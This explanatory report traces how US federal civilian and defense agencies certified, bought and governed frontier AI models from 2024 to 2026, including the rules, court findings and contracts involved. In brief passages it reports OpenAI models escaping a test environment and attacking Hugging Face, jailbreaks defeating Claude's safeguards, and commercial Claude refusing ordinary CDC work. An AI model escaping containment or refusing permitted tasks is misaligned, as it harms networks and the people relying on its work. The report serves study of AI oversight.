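# Frontier AI models in US federal civilian and defense systems, 2024 to 2026

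## How the US government approves and buys an AI model

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. In 2024 US federal agencies used them mainly in pilots. By late 2026 civilian agencies could buy them at almost no cost, the Defense Department had opened a portal to about three million people, and the military was using them on classified networks during operations. (A September 2025 executive order also calls the department the Department of War, a name that appears in many official documents. Only Congress can change the legal name, as Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, points out.)

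This growth came through many separate decisions, such as a security certificate for one product, a discount for another, or a newer model inside a service that agencies already had. For people who study AI risk, this raises the question of whether powerful systems can become embedded in government step by step, without anyone deciding on the overall result. An official who approves one step may have no reason to ask where the steps lead, and by the time somebody does, the system may be hard to remove.

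A 2026 order provides some evidence of how hard it is for agencies to stop using a model. On February 27, after a dispute over contract terms, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's model Claude. Civilian agencies did so quickly. The Treasury had removed Claude by the end of the following week, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in the lawsuit that Anthropic then brought. The Defense Department had six months to comply, and the military reportedly kept using Claude in operations in Iran. *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that commanders had come to depend heavily on Claude. The newspaper reported that if Anthropic told the military to stop, the administration would use "government powers" to keep the model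 until it had a replacement. This is press reporting about a situation that never arose, but it suggests that the military could no longer easily stop using Claude less than two years after defense and intelligence agencies began using it.

Small steps also let an agency learn from limited use and pull back if it goes badly. The protection they give depends on what someone checks at each step.

### Five kinds of review

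Security authorization covers the computer system that hosts a model, while model evaluation tests how the model behaves. An agency examines one application of the model in a use-case review, and its lawyers consider whether the law permits that application in a legal review. Congress and inspectors general, the auditors inside agencies, oversee whole programs, usually after the programs have begun. A model can do well in any one of these reviews and still have serious faults that only another would find.

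**Security authorization.** Most agencies reach frontier models through cloud services. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) certifies the security of these services. It is part of the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency. A certified service has completed a standardized assessment that agencies can use to make their own decisions. FedRAMP does not accept risk on an agency's behalf, so an agency official must still sign an authorization to operate, formally accepting the security risk of running the system.

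Rules that took effect in July 2026 replaced the term "FedRAMP authorization" with "certification". FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026* gives the reason that many people inside and outside government mistook the old term for a blanket acceptance of risk across all agencies. The rules also replaced the levels Low, Moderate and High with Classes A to D, where C corresponds to Moderate and D to High. A higher class means that the provider discloses more and reports more often, not that the service is safer.

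The Defense Department adds its own requirements. Its Impact Levels (IL) grade cloud systems by the sensitivity of their data. IL4 and IL5 cover sensitive but unclassified information, with IL5 the higher of the two, and IL6 covers secret data. *DoD Cloud Authorization Process* (2025), from the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), sets out the sequence. A DISA official issues a provisional authorization with an expiry date, based on FedRAMP's requirements and the department's additions. Each unit that wants the service must then authorize its own use of it.

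These checks cover things like encryption, account privileges, activity logs, backups and the response to break-ins. FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026) lists what providers must show on 20x, the program's newer and faster track, and no indicator concerns how a model behaves. The closest one calls for automated testing of changes to a service, which applies to software in general. FedRAMP once planned to use benchmarks, but only to choose which AI services to review first. GSA's *Making access to AI a priority* (2024) replaced them with model cards, documents that describe a service's intended uses and limitations. The priority criteria that FedRAMP (2025) adopted the following year cover office features such as single sign-on, the separation of customer data, and demand from at least five large agencies, but not the model's behavior.

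ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's product for organizations, was the first service on that priority list. FedRAMP lists it as certified as of January 9, 2026, and now in Class C. OpenAI (2026) announced the Moderate certification in April, when GPT-5.5 was among its most powerful models. On July 9, OpenAI released a new model family, GPT-5.6, to the public. Federal customers got it a day later under the existing certificate, according to Nextgov/FCW's *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* (2026), and by the end of the month several of the models were open to all staff of the Department of Health and Human Services. The certificate covers the cloud service, so OpenAI did not need a new one to add a different model.

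FedRAMP has been making such changes easier, with the stated aim of getting agencies the latest capabilities without undue delay. Providers used to ask the government's permission before significantly changing a certified service. In February, FedRAMP's *Delivering Significant Change* (2026) opened to wide use a process that lets them notify the government instead. FedRAMP says strict change management still applies, but the process relies heavily on the provider's judgment. In draft guidance from May 2025, FedRAMP made the provider "solely responsible" for deciding how significant a change is, and required prior approval only for a change in the security level of the whole service.

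OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 to selected partners in late June for testing that included "engagement with the U.S. government", but FedRAMP's certificate did not depend on the outcome. The model's behavior was a concern that summer. Nextgov/FCW reported that several OpenAI models, including the most advanced of the new family, had broken out of a test environment and attacked the networks of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. FedRAMP examines a company's defenses, and its director, Pete Waterman, responded by urging AI developers to put more resources into cybersecurity when they build and test models.

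**Model evaluation.** In the Anthropic lawsuit, the district court found that the Defense Department and outside cloud providers run security tests and independent evaluations before each new Claude model goes into operational use. The evaluators give the model prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its behavior with baselines for the model and with human responses. Anthropic neither performs nor supervises this work. This account comes from a declaration by an Anthropic executive, but the government also relied on it, so both sides appear to accept it. The ruling does not include any test results or the score a model needs to pass.

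Even a good evaluation covers only the situations that the testers thought to include. The court noted that the risks grow when a model works as an agent, meaning that it uses tools to pursue a goal with little or no supervision.

**Use-case review.** One office might use a model to tidy meeting notes while another uses the same model to help decide benefit claims, and only a review of the particular application will show the difference. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets rules for agencies, introduced such reviews in 2024 and rewrote the rules in 2025. OMB's 2024 purchasing memorandum also tied the reviews to buying, with required practices for AI that affects people's rights or safety. The current rules center on "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with serious effects on rights or safety. A general chat assistant fits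 this scheme badly because it arrives without a defined use and staff find uses for it later. The review therefore depends on somebody noticing that a regular use has become an application. Reviewing applications one at a time also does not show how much an agency has come to rely on AI in total.

**Legal review.** For a military or intelligence use, the relevant law includes the Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches, and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. Tillipman observes that when the government uses a model, it is the first and often the only interpreter of these limits. A company that disagrees can usually dispute the use only afterwards, and a resolution may take months or years. Legal review does not establish whether a model is reliable enough for a lawful task. The law may also lag behind the technology. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that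 AI makes surveillance of Americans possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address".

**Oversight by Congress and inspectors.** Congress could set substantive rules about which AI applications the military may pursue, but a commentary in Lawfare points out that it has so far imposed only some reporting duties and governance structures. The commentary argues that only legislation would outlast a change of supplier or president. Congress can also remove checks. Gledhill warned in *How Acquisition Reform Could Make Military AI More Expensive and Less Safe* that the 2025 defense policy bill would roll back requirements for testing and for the disclosure of contractors' costs. Inspectors general can examine what an agency has done, but they do not approve deployments in advance.

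The Defense Department's January 2026 AI strategy classes authorizations to operate, testing and contracting processes as "blockers" that a new Barrier Removal Board can waive. The legal commentary *Governance as a “Blocker”* objects that this turns governance from a baseline into a negotiable exception. The department argues in the strategy that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

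### What the developer can still control

Developers set their own limits on what a model will do, and the August 2026 ruling describes three layers of limits for Claude. The first is training, which Anthropic uses to make the model follow human values and intentions more reliably. The second is real-time monitoring, with safeguards that detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene. The third is the usage policy, the contract terms that state what customers may not do with the developer's model.

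A model's training still applies inside a government network because it is part of the model. It can also interfere with the government's work. In 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts, and Anthropic had to work with its partners and the government to fix the problem. Anthropic offers separate models called Claude Gov to national security customers.

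Claude Gov's monitoring is limited to a safeguard that records risk scores for prompts but cannot intervene. Anthropic cannot see these scores or the Defense Department's prompts, and it cannot alter a deployed model or shut it down. To change anything, it must supply a new model, which the department can test first.

In January 2026 the Defense Department version of Anthropic's usage policy allowed several things that the commercial version did not, including offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence. It had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The district court called the policy "a purely contractual limit", since Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing it and does not directly see how the department uses the model.

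A developer is better placed to enforce limits on a model's use if it keeps the model on infrastructure it controls. OpenAI says that its February 2026 agreement with the Pentagon covers only cloud deployment and that the company retains control over access, monitoring and enforcement. If that is accurate, OpenAI could block a forbidden use as it happens. Tillipman thinks this may be the most meaningful protection on offer. But the agreement also allows the government "any lawful use" of the model, and she finds it unclear which term would prevail if OpenAI's safeguards blocked something lawful.

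### Ways of buying, and who sets the terms

An agency can buy the same model through several routes, and the route affects whose conditions apply. Approval is separate from buying, and GSA warns agencies that they may need an authorization to operate before they buy or use an AI service.

Civilian agencies usually buy through the GSA schedule, a catalogue of products with prices and terms that GSA has negotiated in advance. OneGov, a GSA program that began in April 2025, adds temporary discounts. GSA negotiates once on behalf of many agencies, which gives it considerable bargaining power. It has proposed a clause that would stop AI systems from refusing requests because of the supplier's own policies. Ordinary federal contracts favor the government in other ways. The government can end a contract for its own convenience or order changes, while a contractor in a dispute must normally keep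 working and seek money later.

An agency can also get a model through a cloud provider it already uses. Microsoft offers OpenAI's models in its Azure government cloud, which is approved up to FedRAMP High and IL5, and in its Azure IL6 environment for secret data. The agency deals with Microsoft and benefits from security approvals Microsoft already holds. The developer's conditions reach the user only through the provider's contracts.

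When a contractor builds the model into its own product, the developer is even further removed from the government. A private agreement between the developer and the contractor may then govern the model's use, with rights and remedies that differ from those in any contract the developer has with the government. Claude, for example, reached classified networks as part of the Maven Smart System, military software from the data company Palantir. The Washington Post reported that Claude was proposing targets there during the Iran campaign. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Anthropic, later complained that the company had questioned a military use of Claude. He said the terms of Anthropic's contract with the "Prime contractor" permitted that use. Anthropic had raised its question with a software vendor rather than directly with the department.

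The Defense Department can also sign what the law calls an "other transaction", a flexible agreement often used for prototypes. These agreements fall outside the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's main rulebook for contracts, and outside the statute that normally governs contract disputes. Almost every term is negotiable, including how to settle disagreements and who may end the agreement. A developer with a model the department badly wants can secure unusual limits, but if it fails to negotiate a protection, there may be no default rule that provides one. In July 2025 the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office gave Anthropic a two-year agreement of this type worth up to $200 million.

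The public often cannot tell which arrangement applies. When OpenAI announced its Pentagon deal, it used the words "agreement", "contract" and "deal" interchangeably and did not identify the legal form. Tillipman argues that without that information, outsiders cannot judge whether a company's announced limits are enforceable.

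## 2024: the first federal rules and the first classified deployments

The use-case reviews that OMB introduced in 2024 stem from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023. The order also promoted AI in government by discouraging agencies from banning generative AI outright and leading FedRAMP to begin planning which AI services to review first. It directed OMB to write rules for the government's ordinary systems and national security officials to draft separate rules for military and intelligence systems. OMB finished in March 2024, but the national security rules did not appear until October. By then Microsoft had been running GPT-4 on an isolated network for intelligence agencies for more than five months.

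### The rules for ordinary systems

OMB's March memorandum, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Young, 2024), known as M-24-10, singled out two categories of AI use. A use was "rights-impacting" if the AI's output was a principal basis for a decision with a serious effect on someone's civil rights, privacy, equal opportunities or access to important government services. It was "safety-impacting" if the output could significantly affect human life, the environment, critical infrastructure or strategic assets. OMB presumed that certain purposes, such as controlling a dam's safety functions or deciding who may receive benefits, belonged in these categories. An agency's chief AI officer could overturn the presumption for a particular application, but had to document a risk assessment first and report to OMB within 30 days.

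Agencies had until December 1, 2024 to apply minimum practices to both kinds of AI or stop using it. The first was an impact assessment, which stated the AI's purpose, the benefit the agency expected, how the system might fail and whom a failure would affect. The agency also had to judge whether the data behind the AI suited the task. If the benefits did not "meaningfully outweigh" the risks, the agency was not supposed to use the AI.

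Agencies next had to test the system under conditions as close as possible to real use. OMB recognized that they would often be buying models whose code and training data they could not inspect. They could test such models by querying the service and studying its answers, or by giving the vendor test data and getting the results back. The second option is weaker because the vendor runs the test on its own product. Someone who had not helped develop the system then had to review the assessment and the test results.

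After launch, agencies had to monitor the AI for declining performance, train the staff who operated it, and decide which of its actions required further human oversight. At least once a year, and after any significant modification, people had to review the application and test it again. Replacing the model behind a benefits system would probably have counted as a significant modification under M-24-10, so the agency would have had to repeat the test. FedRAMP's certificates work differently, as became clear in 2026 when GPT-5.6 arrived in ChatGPT Enterprise. For rights-impacting AI, agencies had further duties, including notifying people harmed by a decision and giving them a way to appeal to a human.

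A chief AI officer could waive any of these practices for a specific application by finding in writing that compliance would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The second ground is broad, but agencies had to report each waiver to OMB within 30 days and publish a summary with the justification, as far as the law and government policy allowed. Agencies could also ask OMB for a single extension of up to a year.

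The memorandum's largest gap was that it did not cover AI used as a component of a national security system, a legal category that includes classified systems and those used for intelligence, weapons or the command of military forces. Young pointed to other policies for these systems, including the memorandum that the White House had not yet written. OMB encouraged intelligence agencies to follow the minimum practices on their other systems but did not require it. The Defense Department had to follow the practices on its other systems, but it was exempt from the public inventory in which other agencies listed their AI applications individually, and had to release only totals.

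M-24-10 therefore applied its strictest checks to systems such as benefits software, and none to the networks where a model might help plan a military operation. OMB replaced the memorandum in April 2025, four months after the compliance deadline.

### The rules for national security systems

The White House filled the gap on October 24, 2024, with the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Biden, 2024), also known as NSM-25. The memorandum argued that the United States risked losing ground to competitors if it did not adopt AI with "responsible speed". It told agencies to approve AI for national security systems faster and to make it easier for companies new to government work to sell to them. Most of the limits were in a companion document, the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National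 Security* (2024).

The framework prohibited some uses altogether. Agencies could not use AI to track people solely because they had exercised a constitutional right such as free speech, or to infer a person's religion or political identity from biometric data alone. AI could not make the final decision on an asylum claim. A human had to stay "in the loop" for actions critical to a presidential decision to use nuclear weapons.

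Other prohibited uses were allowed under certain conditions. The military could use AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike, but only after rigorous testing and with trained staff overseeing the estimates. An intelligence agency could circulate a report based solely on AI output as long as it gave readers sufficient warning.

The framework's next category after prohibited uses was "high-impact" uses, in which AI output was a principal basis for a decision that could create or worsen significant risks to national security, human rights, safety and several other interests. Its examples included identifying people in real time by biometrics alone for military or police action, classifying someone as a suspected terrorist, and using AI as the only means of producing finished intelligence analysis. Proposing military targets was not among the examples, though it could have met the general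 definition. Each agency decided for itself whether a use met that definition. The framework left AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to Directive 3000.09, the Defense Department's existing policy on such weapons.

For high-impact uses, the framework required much the same practices as M-24-10, including an impact assessment, realistic testing, trained operators and regular monitoring. It was less strict in some respects, requiring an independent evaluation only "to the extent practicable" and allowing a waiver where compliance would do "exceptionally grave damage to national security". Waivers lasted up to a year and were renewable. The public would see the number of waivers but not the reasons for them.

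The framework was strict in other respects. A chief AI officer who granted a waiver had to tell the head of the department and the president's national security adviser within three days. Agencies also had to send the adviser a yearly inventory of their high-impact uses. But agencies had 180 days, until April 22, 2025, to start the minimum practices, so these were not yet mandatory for the deployments of 2024.

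### Testing by the AI Safety Institute

Both sets of rules covered how agencies used AI. The government's body for testing the models themselves was the US AI Safety Institute, a unit of the Commerce Department that was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. On August 29, 2024, the Institute announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. Each company agreed to give the Institute access to its major new models before and after their public release, and to work with it on research into the models' risks and how to reduce them. The agreements were voluntary and did not give the Institute power to block a release.

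The Institute and its British counterpart published two joint evaluations, the first in November, on an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The American testers tried publicly known "jailbreaks", prompts meant to make a model ignore its restrictions, and in most cases these got past the safeguards. In December the two institutes reported that OpenAI's o1 performed about as well as comparable models on most tests but solved some cryptography challenges that the others could not. The testers could evidently find weaknesses before a model reached the public, but no rule required a government buyer to wait for their results or act on them.

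In NSM-25, Biden made the Institute the government's main contact for voluntary testing and asked it to test at least two frontier models within 180 days, before their release. The tests were meant to show whether a model could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons, act maliciously on its own, or automate the development of other models with these abilities. The National Security Agency was to set up classified tests for cyber risks, and the Energy Department was to do the same for nuclear risks.

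These tests address the danger a model poses when anyone can use it, not whether it is reliable enough to summarize intercepted messages or help an officer plan an operation. The memorandum stated that the Institute's responsibilities did not extend to evaluating AI for the government's own national security use, so agencies considering such a use had to evaluate the models themselves. They had some advantages as testers because they knew the task and could use secret data, but they also wanted the model.

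### How developers relaxed their limits

On January 10, 2024, while the government was writing its rules, OpenAI removed the words "military and warfare" from its usage policy. The old policy banned activity with a "high risk of physical harm" and gave "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as examples. The new one told users not to "harm yourself or others" and still gave developing or using weapons as an example. The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024) revealed the change, which OpenAI had not announced. OpenAI said it rewrote the policy to make it clearer and easier to read.

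After the article appeared, OpenAI gave a more specific reason. It was working with DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, on tools to secure open-source software. A spokesperson told Army Technology that it had been unclear whether the old ban on "military" uses allowed such work. This reasonably explains why OpenAI wanted a narrower ban, but the new wording could allow much more than cybersecurity. OpenAI declined to tell The Intercept whether the rule against harm covered all military use. Heidy Khlaaf, a specialist in the safety of autonomous systems, told the outlet that the new policy put legality ahead of safety, since much military activity is lawful. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who studies AI, thought it let OpenAI support military operations as long as the company avoided weapons development, narrowly defined.

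Anthropic kept its general restrictions but made exceptions for some government customers. Its *Usage Policy* (2024), in effect from June 6, still prohibited using Claude to make weapons, to track people without their consent or for "battlefield management applications". One clause let the company negotiate different restrictions with "certain governmental customers" if it judged the safeguards adequate. *Expanding access to Claude for government*, published the same month, described the first exceptions. Selected agencies could use Claude for legally authorized analysis of foreign intelligence, such as uncovering sabotage campaigns or giving early warning of military activity. The company said it still banned disinformation, censorship, malicious cyber operations, and the design or use of weapons.

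The exceptions applied only to models at AI Safety Level 2, a tier in Anthropic's scheme for matching safeguards to a model's dangerous capabilities. None of its models had yet gone beyond that level, so the condition did not keep any of them from government customers. By January 2026, the Defense Department's terms had dropped the ban on cyber operations.

Anyone could compare OpenAI's old and new policies, as The Intercept did. Anthropic kept a stricter rule for most customers, but outsiders had to rely on the company's summary of what it had agreed with the government.

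The acceptable use policy for Llama, Meta's family of openly available models, prohibited "military" and "warfare" uses as well as espionage. On November 4, Meta announced that US agencies working on defense and national security, and contractors such as Lockheed Martin, Palantir and Anduril, could use Llama anyway. Users can download Llama and run it on their own computers, so Meta has no technical means of seeing what a military user does with it.

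### The first models on classified networks

Microsoft told Bloomberg in May 2024 that, after 18 months of work, it had deployed GPT-4 for US intelligence agencies in a cloud with no connection to the internet. To keep secret information out of the model, GPT-4 could read the files that users gave it but could not learn from them. The service went live on May 2 but still needed testing and accreditation by the intelligence agencies.

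Little else is public about how anyone reviewed the service. M-24-10 did not apply because this was a national security system, and the October framework did not yet exist. The Safety Institute had no agreement with OpenAI until August. It is unclear whether OpenAI's old ban on military use would have mattered, since the agencies were dealing with Microsoft. The network's isolation protected against leaks but could not make the model's answers more accurate.

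In June, Anthropic made Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Sonnet available in Amazon's marketplace for the intelligence agencies and in Amazon's cloud region for government customers. Anthropic said both met strict government security standards. It also said it had given the UK's AI Safety Institute early access to a newer model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and that the British testers had shared their results with the American institute. The testers evaluated the newer model's behavior, but not the two models already offered to agencies or any intelligence task.

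On November 7, Anthropic, Palantir and Amazon announced that US defense and intelligence agencies could use Claude 3 and 3.5 models inside Palantir's software, which military staff already used. Amazon supplied the cloud, and Palantir's environment was approved for secret data at IL6. The companies said that Claude would help officials process large amounts of data, find patterns and review documents, and that officials would keep their authority over decisions. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) describes Anthropic as the first frontier AI company to deploy its models on the government's classified networks. This is consistent with Microsoft's earlier launch if "first" refers only to companies deploying their own models.

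There is more evidence of review for Claude than for GPT-4, but most of it concerns security. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the Defense Department gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. The clearance means the government trusts the company with classified work, but the vetting does not test the company's products. The department and cloud providers also evaluate new Claude models, but they do not appear to have published results for the 2024 models.

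The companies announced the arrangement two weeks after the national security framework was issued. The framework's prohibitions already applied to anything an agency did with Claude on a classified network. Its assessment and testing requirements did not take effect until April 2025, so Claude could become part of classified work before anyone had to complete the new reviews. Those requirements covered only high-impact uses, and would not normally have applied to an analyst who used Claude to sort documents before writing a report.

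Llama's adoption is harder to trace because Meta opened the model to many agencies and contractors at once and let them adapt it as they wished. On the day of Meta's announcement, Scale AI, a company that prepares data for AI developers, introduced a version called Defense Llama and promoted it for military planning and intelligence work. The framework covered such uses on national security systems. No government review of Defense Llama from before its launch appears to be public, and Meta's permission does not show that any agency had evaluated it.

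The Defense Department had been more hesitant than these announcements suggest. In November 2023 its deputy secretary, Kathleen Hicks, said that most of the AI tools on offer were not "technically mature enough to comply with our ethical AI principles", a remark The Intercept quoted in its article on OpenAI. Hicks had set up Task Force Lima that August to collect and assess possible uses of generative AI in the department and to study the risks. The task force was not meant to put a particular system into service.

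On December 11, 2024, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which had run the task force, announced that an AI Rapid Capabilities Cell would replace it. The task force had studied the technology, and the Cell was meant to get it into use. The Cell had about $100 million for pilots and experiments in areas including command and control, operational planning, intelligence, weapons testing, cyber operations, and office work such as finance and personnel. Which rules applied would depend on the pilot. M-24-10 covered an ordinary finance system, while the framework covered a tool for planning operations. The framework's minimum practices would take effect four months later.

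### Which national security rules are still in force

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on his first day in office in January 2025. NSM-25 and its framework formally remained in place for more than 16 months after that, including when the military reportedly used Claude during operations in Iran in early 2026. It is unknown whether the Defense Department followed them. The framework called for a yearly count of waivers, which would have given some indication, but no count appears to be public.

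Trump ended both on June 5, 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) "rescinds and replaces" NSM-25 "and associated guidance", which on the most natural reading includes the framework. According to the memorandum, earlier administrations slowed AI adoption through "undue bureaucracy" and created dependence on single vendors. The memorandum requires AI to be reliable and controllable, requires agencies to test it, and forbids unlawful surveillance. It has no list of prohibited uses comparable to the 2024 list and does not itself require an impact assessment before a high-impact use.

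The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, objected to this loss of detail, arguing in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that agencies now have little guidance on how to protect the rights the memorandum mentions. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees the memorandum and an executive order from the same week as a turn toward caution after a period in which the administration had placed fairly few restrictions on AI companies. Klare may be right about the administration's overall direction, but the text supports EPIC on the 2024 safeguards, because the memorandum drops the old prohibitions and required practices and leaves their replacements to later documents.

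One of those documents is a new policy for AI in national security systems, which was due by September 3, 2026. The White House wants it to match the rules for civilian agencies "to the extent appropriate", so requirements for high-impact uses could return. The other is an update of Directive 3000.09, due on the same date. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, described the update as still pending in late July. Neither document appears to have come out since, although parts of the policy may be classified. The 2023 version of the directive governs autonomous weapons until an update takes effect.

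It is less clear whether the instructions that individual departments wrote to carry out the framework still apply. "Associated guidance" could include them, but the memorandum also directs agencies to revise their existing policies once the new one is out, which suggests that some remain in use until then. Congress gave one principle from 2024 a firmer basis by declaring, in that December's defense policy act, that AI should not compromise the requirement for "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. This statement of policy has no enforcement mechanism of its own, but a president cannot rescind it by memorandum.

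## January to June 2025: ChatGPT Gov, Claude Gov and the rewritten rules

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, but the rules OMB had written under it stayed in force, including M-24-10, whose minimum practices had become binding less than two months earlier. On January 23 Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which began a review of the policies he had inherited, as Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* (2025) explains. OMB issued replacement rules on April 3. In the meantime, OpenAI launched a government version of ChatGPT, and the Defense Department started using models that Anthropic had built for national security work.

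### ChatGPT Gov

OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Gov* (2025), published on January 28, describes a product much like ChatGPT Enterprise. Agency staff could upload text and images, share conversations with colleagues and use GPT-4o, then the company's flagship model. They could also build custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT set up for a particular task, and share them internally.

OpenAI runs ChatGPT Enterprise for its customers, but agencies had to host ChatGPT Gov themselves. An agency installed it in its own Microsoft Azure commercial or government cloud, and the software accessed GPT-4o through Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service. Microsoft remained responsible for the underlying cloud. The agency did the work OpenAI would otherwise have done, such as managing accounts and protecting stored conversations, and had to show that its installation met the government's security and privacy rules.

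OpenAI said self-hosting would make it easier for agencies to manage requirements such as IL5, FedRAMP High and the rules for criminal justice data, and would speed up their internal authorization for sensitive information. Agencies had to meet these standards themselves, as ChatGPT Gov did not already hold the certifications.

The arrangement also let agencies start while ChatGPT Enterprise was still going through FedRAMP, the federal security review, and had no accreditation for nonpublic data. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's chief product officer, called the review a "long process" and could not give a timeline, but said Trump was looking at ways to streamline it, according to a CNBC report carried by NBC Bay Area. FedRAMP certified ChatGPT Enterprise almost a year later, whereas OpenAI expected the first customers to be using ChatGPT Gov within about a month.

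OpenAI said that more than 90,000 people at more than 3,500 federal, state and local agencies had sent over 18 million messages on ChatGPT since the start of 2024. ChatGPT Gov was new, so these figures cover earlier ChatGPT products. There are only a few hundred federal agencies, so most of the 3,500 must have been state or local, but OpenAI gave no separate federal total. On average, each agency had about 26 users and each user sent about 200 messages in 13 months, which suggests that use was wide but fairly light. The message count doesn't distinguish between editing emails and deciding cases.

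The federal uses OpenAI cited were low-risk or experimental. The Air Force Research Laboratory used ChatGPT Enterprise for administrative tasks, basic coding and AI education. Los Alamos National Laboratory used it for research, and its bioscience division was studying how scientists could safely use models like GPT-4o in the laboratory. But Felipe Millon, who led OpenAI's federal sales, expected agencies that handle sensitive data, including those in defense, law enforcement and health care, to benefit most.

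In those fields, a custom GPT could easily need a use-case review. If a personnel officer built one to screen job applicants, M-24-10 presumed it was rights-impacting, and the agency had to assess and test it before using it. OpenAI's usage policies also applied, but the company did not explain how it would detect violations in a cloud the agency controlled.

### Claude Gov

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the Defense Department began using Claude Gov in March 2025 through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. One partner was Palantir, whose software gave users access to Claude on classified networks, Anthropic said that July. Anthropic announced the models publicly on June 6 in *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (2025). It said agencies "at the highest level of U.S. national security" were already using them, and suggested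 applications including strategic planning, operational support, intelligence analysis and threat assessment. OpenAI won a defense contract the same month.

Claude Gov had looser limits than the commercial model in its training, monitoring and usage policy. Anthropic trained it to refuse less often. The June announcement mentioned this only for classified material, which analysts routinely handle and an ordinary model might decline to discuss. Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), which opened its lawsuit against the government, describes the change more broadly, listing military operations and threat analysis among the requests that Claude Gov is less likely to refuse.

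Fewer refusals make the model more useful to an intelligence agency but weaken the one safeguard that still works on a network the developer cannot see. Anthropic said that Claude Gov went through the same safety testing as its other models, but did not give the results. Results for the commercial models would be a poor substitute, because Anthropic had changed how Claude Gov responds to sensitive requests.

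Claude Gov's monitor scores prompts but cannot block them or report to Anthropic. This keeps classified information from the company, but it also leaves the government to police its own use. Only the government or one of its contractors could review the scores.

The usage policy was also more permissive, as it had been for selected agencies since 2024. The court's list of permitted uses, which includes offensive cyber operations, describes the terms in January 2026. The March 2025 terms may have been narrower. The bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare applied throughout.

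### What the government checked before using Claude

The court record documents an 18-month vetting for Anthropic's facility clearance and two security approvals for Claude. In June 2025, GSA and the Defense Department authorized Claude through FedRAMP for work at the High level and at IL4 and IL5.

The June authorizations covered only unclassified work and came three months after the Defense Department started using Claude Gov. Its use on classified networks depended on separate approvals, such as the IL6 approval that Palantir's environment already had in 2024, and none of these approvals involved testing how the model behaved.

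The Defense Department and cloud providers evaluate each new Claude model, and those evaluations would have covered Claude Gov's behavior. Anthropic also said in its complaint that in 2024 it became the first frontier developer to work with the Energy Department on evaluating a model in a Top Secret environment. The complaint does not give the results of that evaluation, which came before Claude Gov.

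The civilian rules did not apply to Claude Gov on these networks. Thomson Reuters' *OMB issues first Trump 2.0-era requirements* (2025) notes that M-24-10's replacement also excluded national security systems. The minimum practices in the 2024 national security framework took effect on April 22, so the Defense Department had about a month or more to start using Claude Gov before it had to complete an impact assessment for any high-impact use.

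### High-impact AI under the new rules

OMB could not simply abolish M-24-10. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2025) explains that laws passed in 2020 and 2022 required OMB to issue guidance on agencies' use of AI. OMB instead replaced the memorandum with M-25-21, which kept much of its structure. The full text of M-25-21 is in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, under the title *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025).

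M-25-21 merged rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI into a single category, "high-impact" AI. Agencies still had to have a chief AI officer, publish inventories of their AI applications, and follow minimum practices for the most consequential ones or stop using them. The practices themselves changed in several ways:

| | M-24-10 (March 2024) | M-25-21 (April 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for minimum practices | December 1, 2024 | April 3, 2026 |
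| Testing before use | Conditions close to real use; results should show that the AI delivers its benefits and that the agency can control the risks | Tests and risk plans that reflect expected real-world outcomes |
| Independent review | Reviewer must ensure that benefits outweigh risks | Reviewer raises concerns with the official who accepts the risk |
| Later reviews | At least once a year and after significant modifications, with new tests | Periodic, on the agency's own schedule, with a procedure for significant modifications |
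| Discrimination | Tests for disparities between demographic groups, and steps to reduce them | Plans to address expected harms such as unlawful discrimination |
| Notice of a harmful decision | Yes, for rights-impacting AI | No express requirement |
| Human review and appeal | Yes, where practicable, for rights-impacting AI | Yes, when appropriate |
| Right to choose a human instead | Yes, where practicable, for rights-impacting AI | Only in pilots, when possible |
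| Pilots in real conditions | No general exemption | Exempt under certain conditions |
| Waivers | Chief AI officer only | Chief AI officer only |

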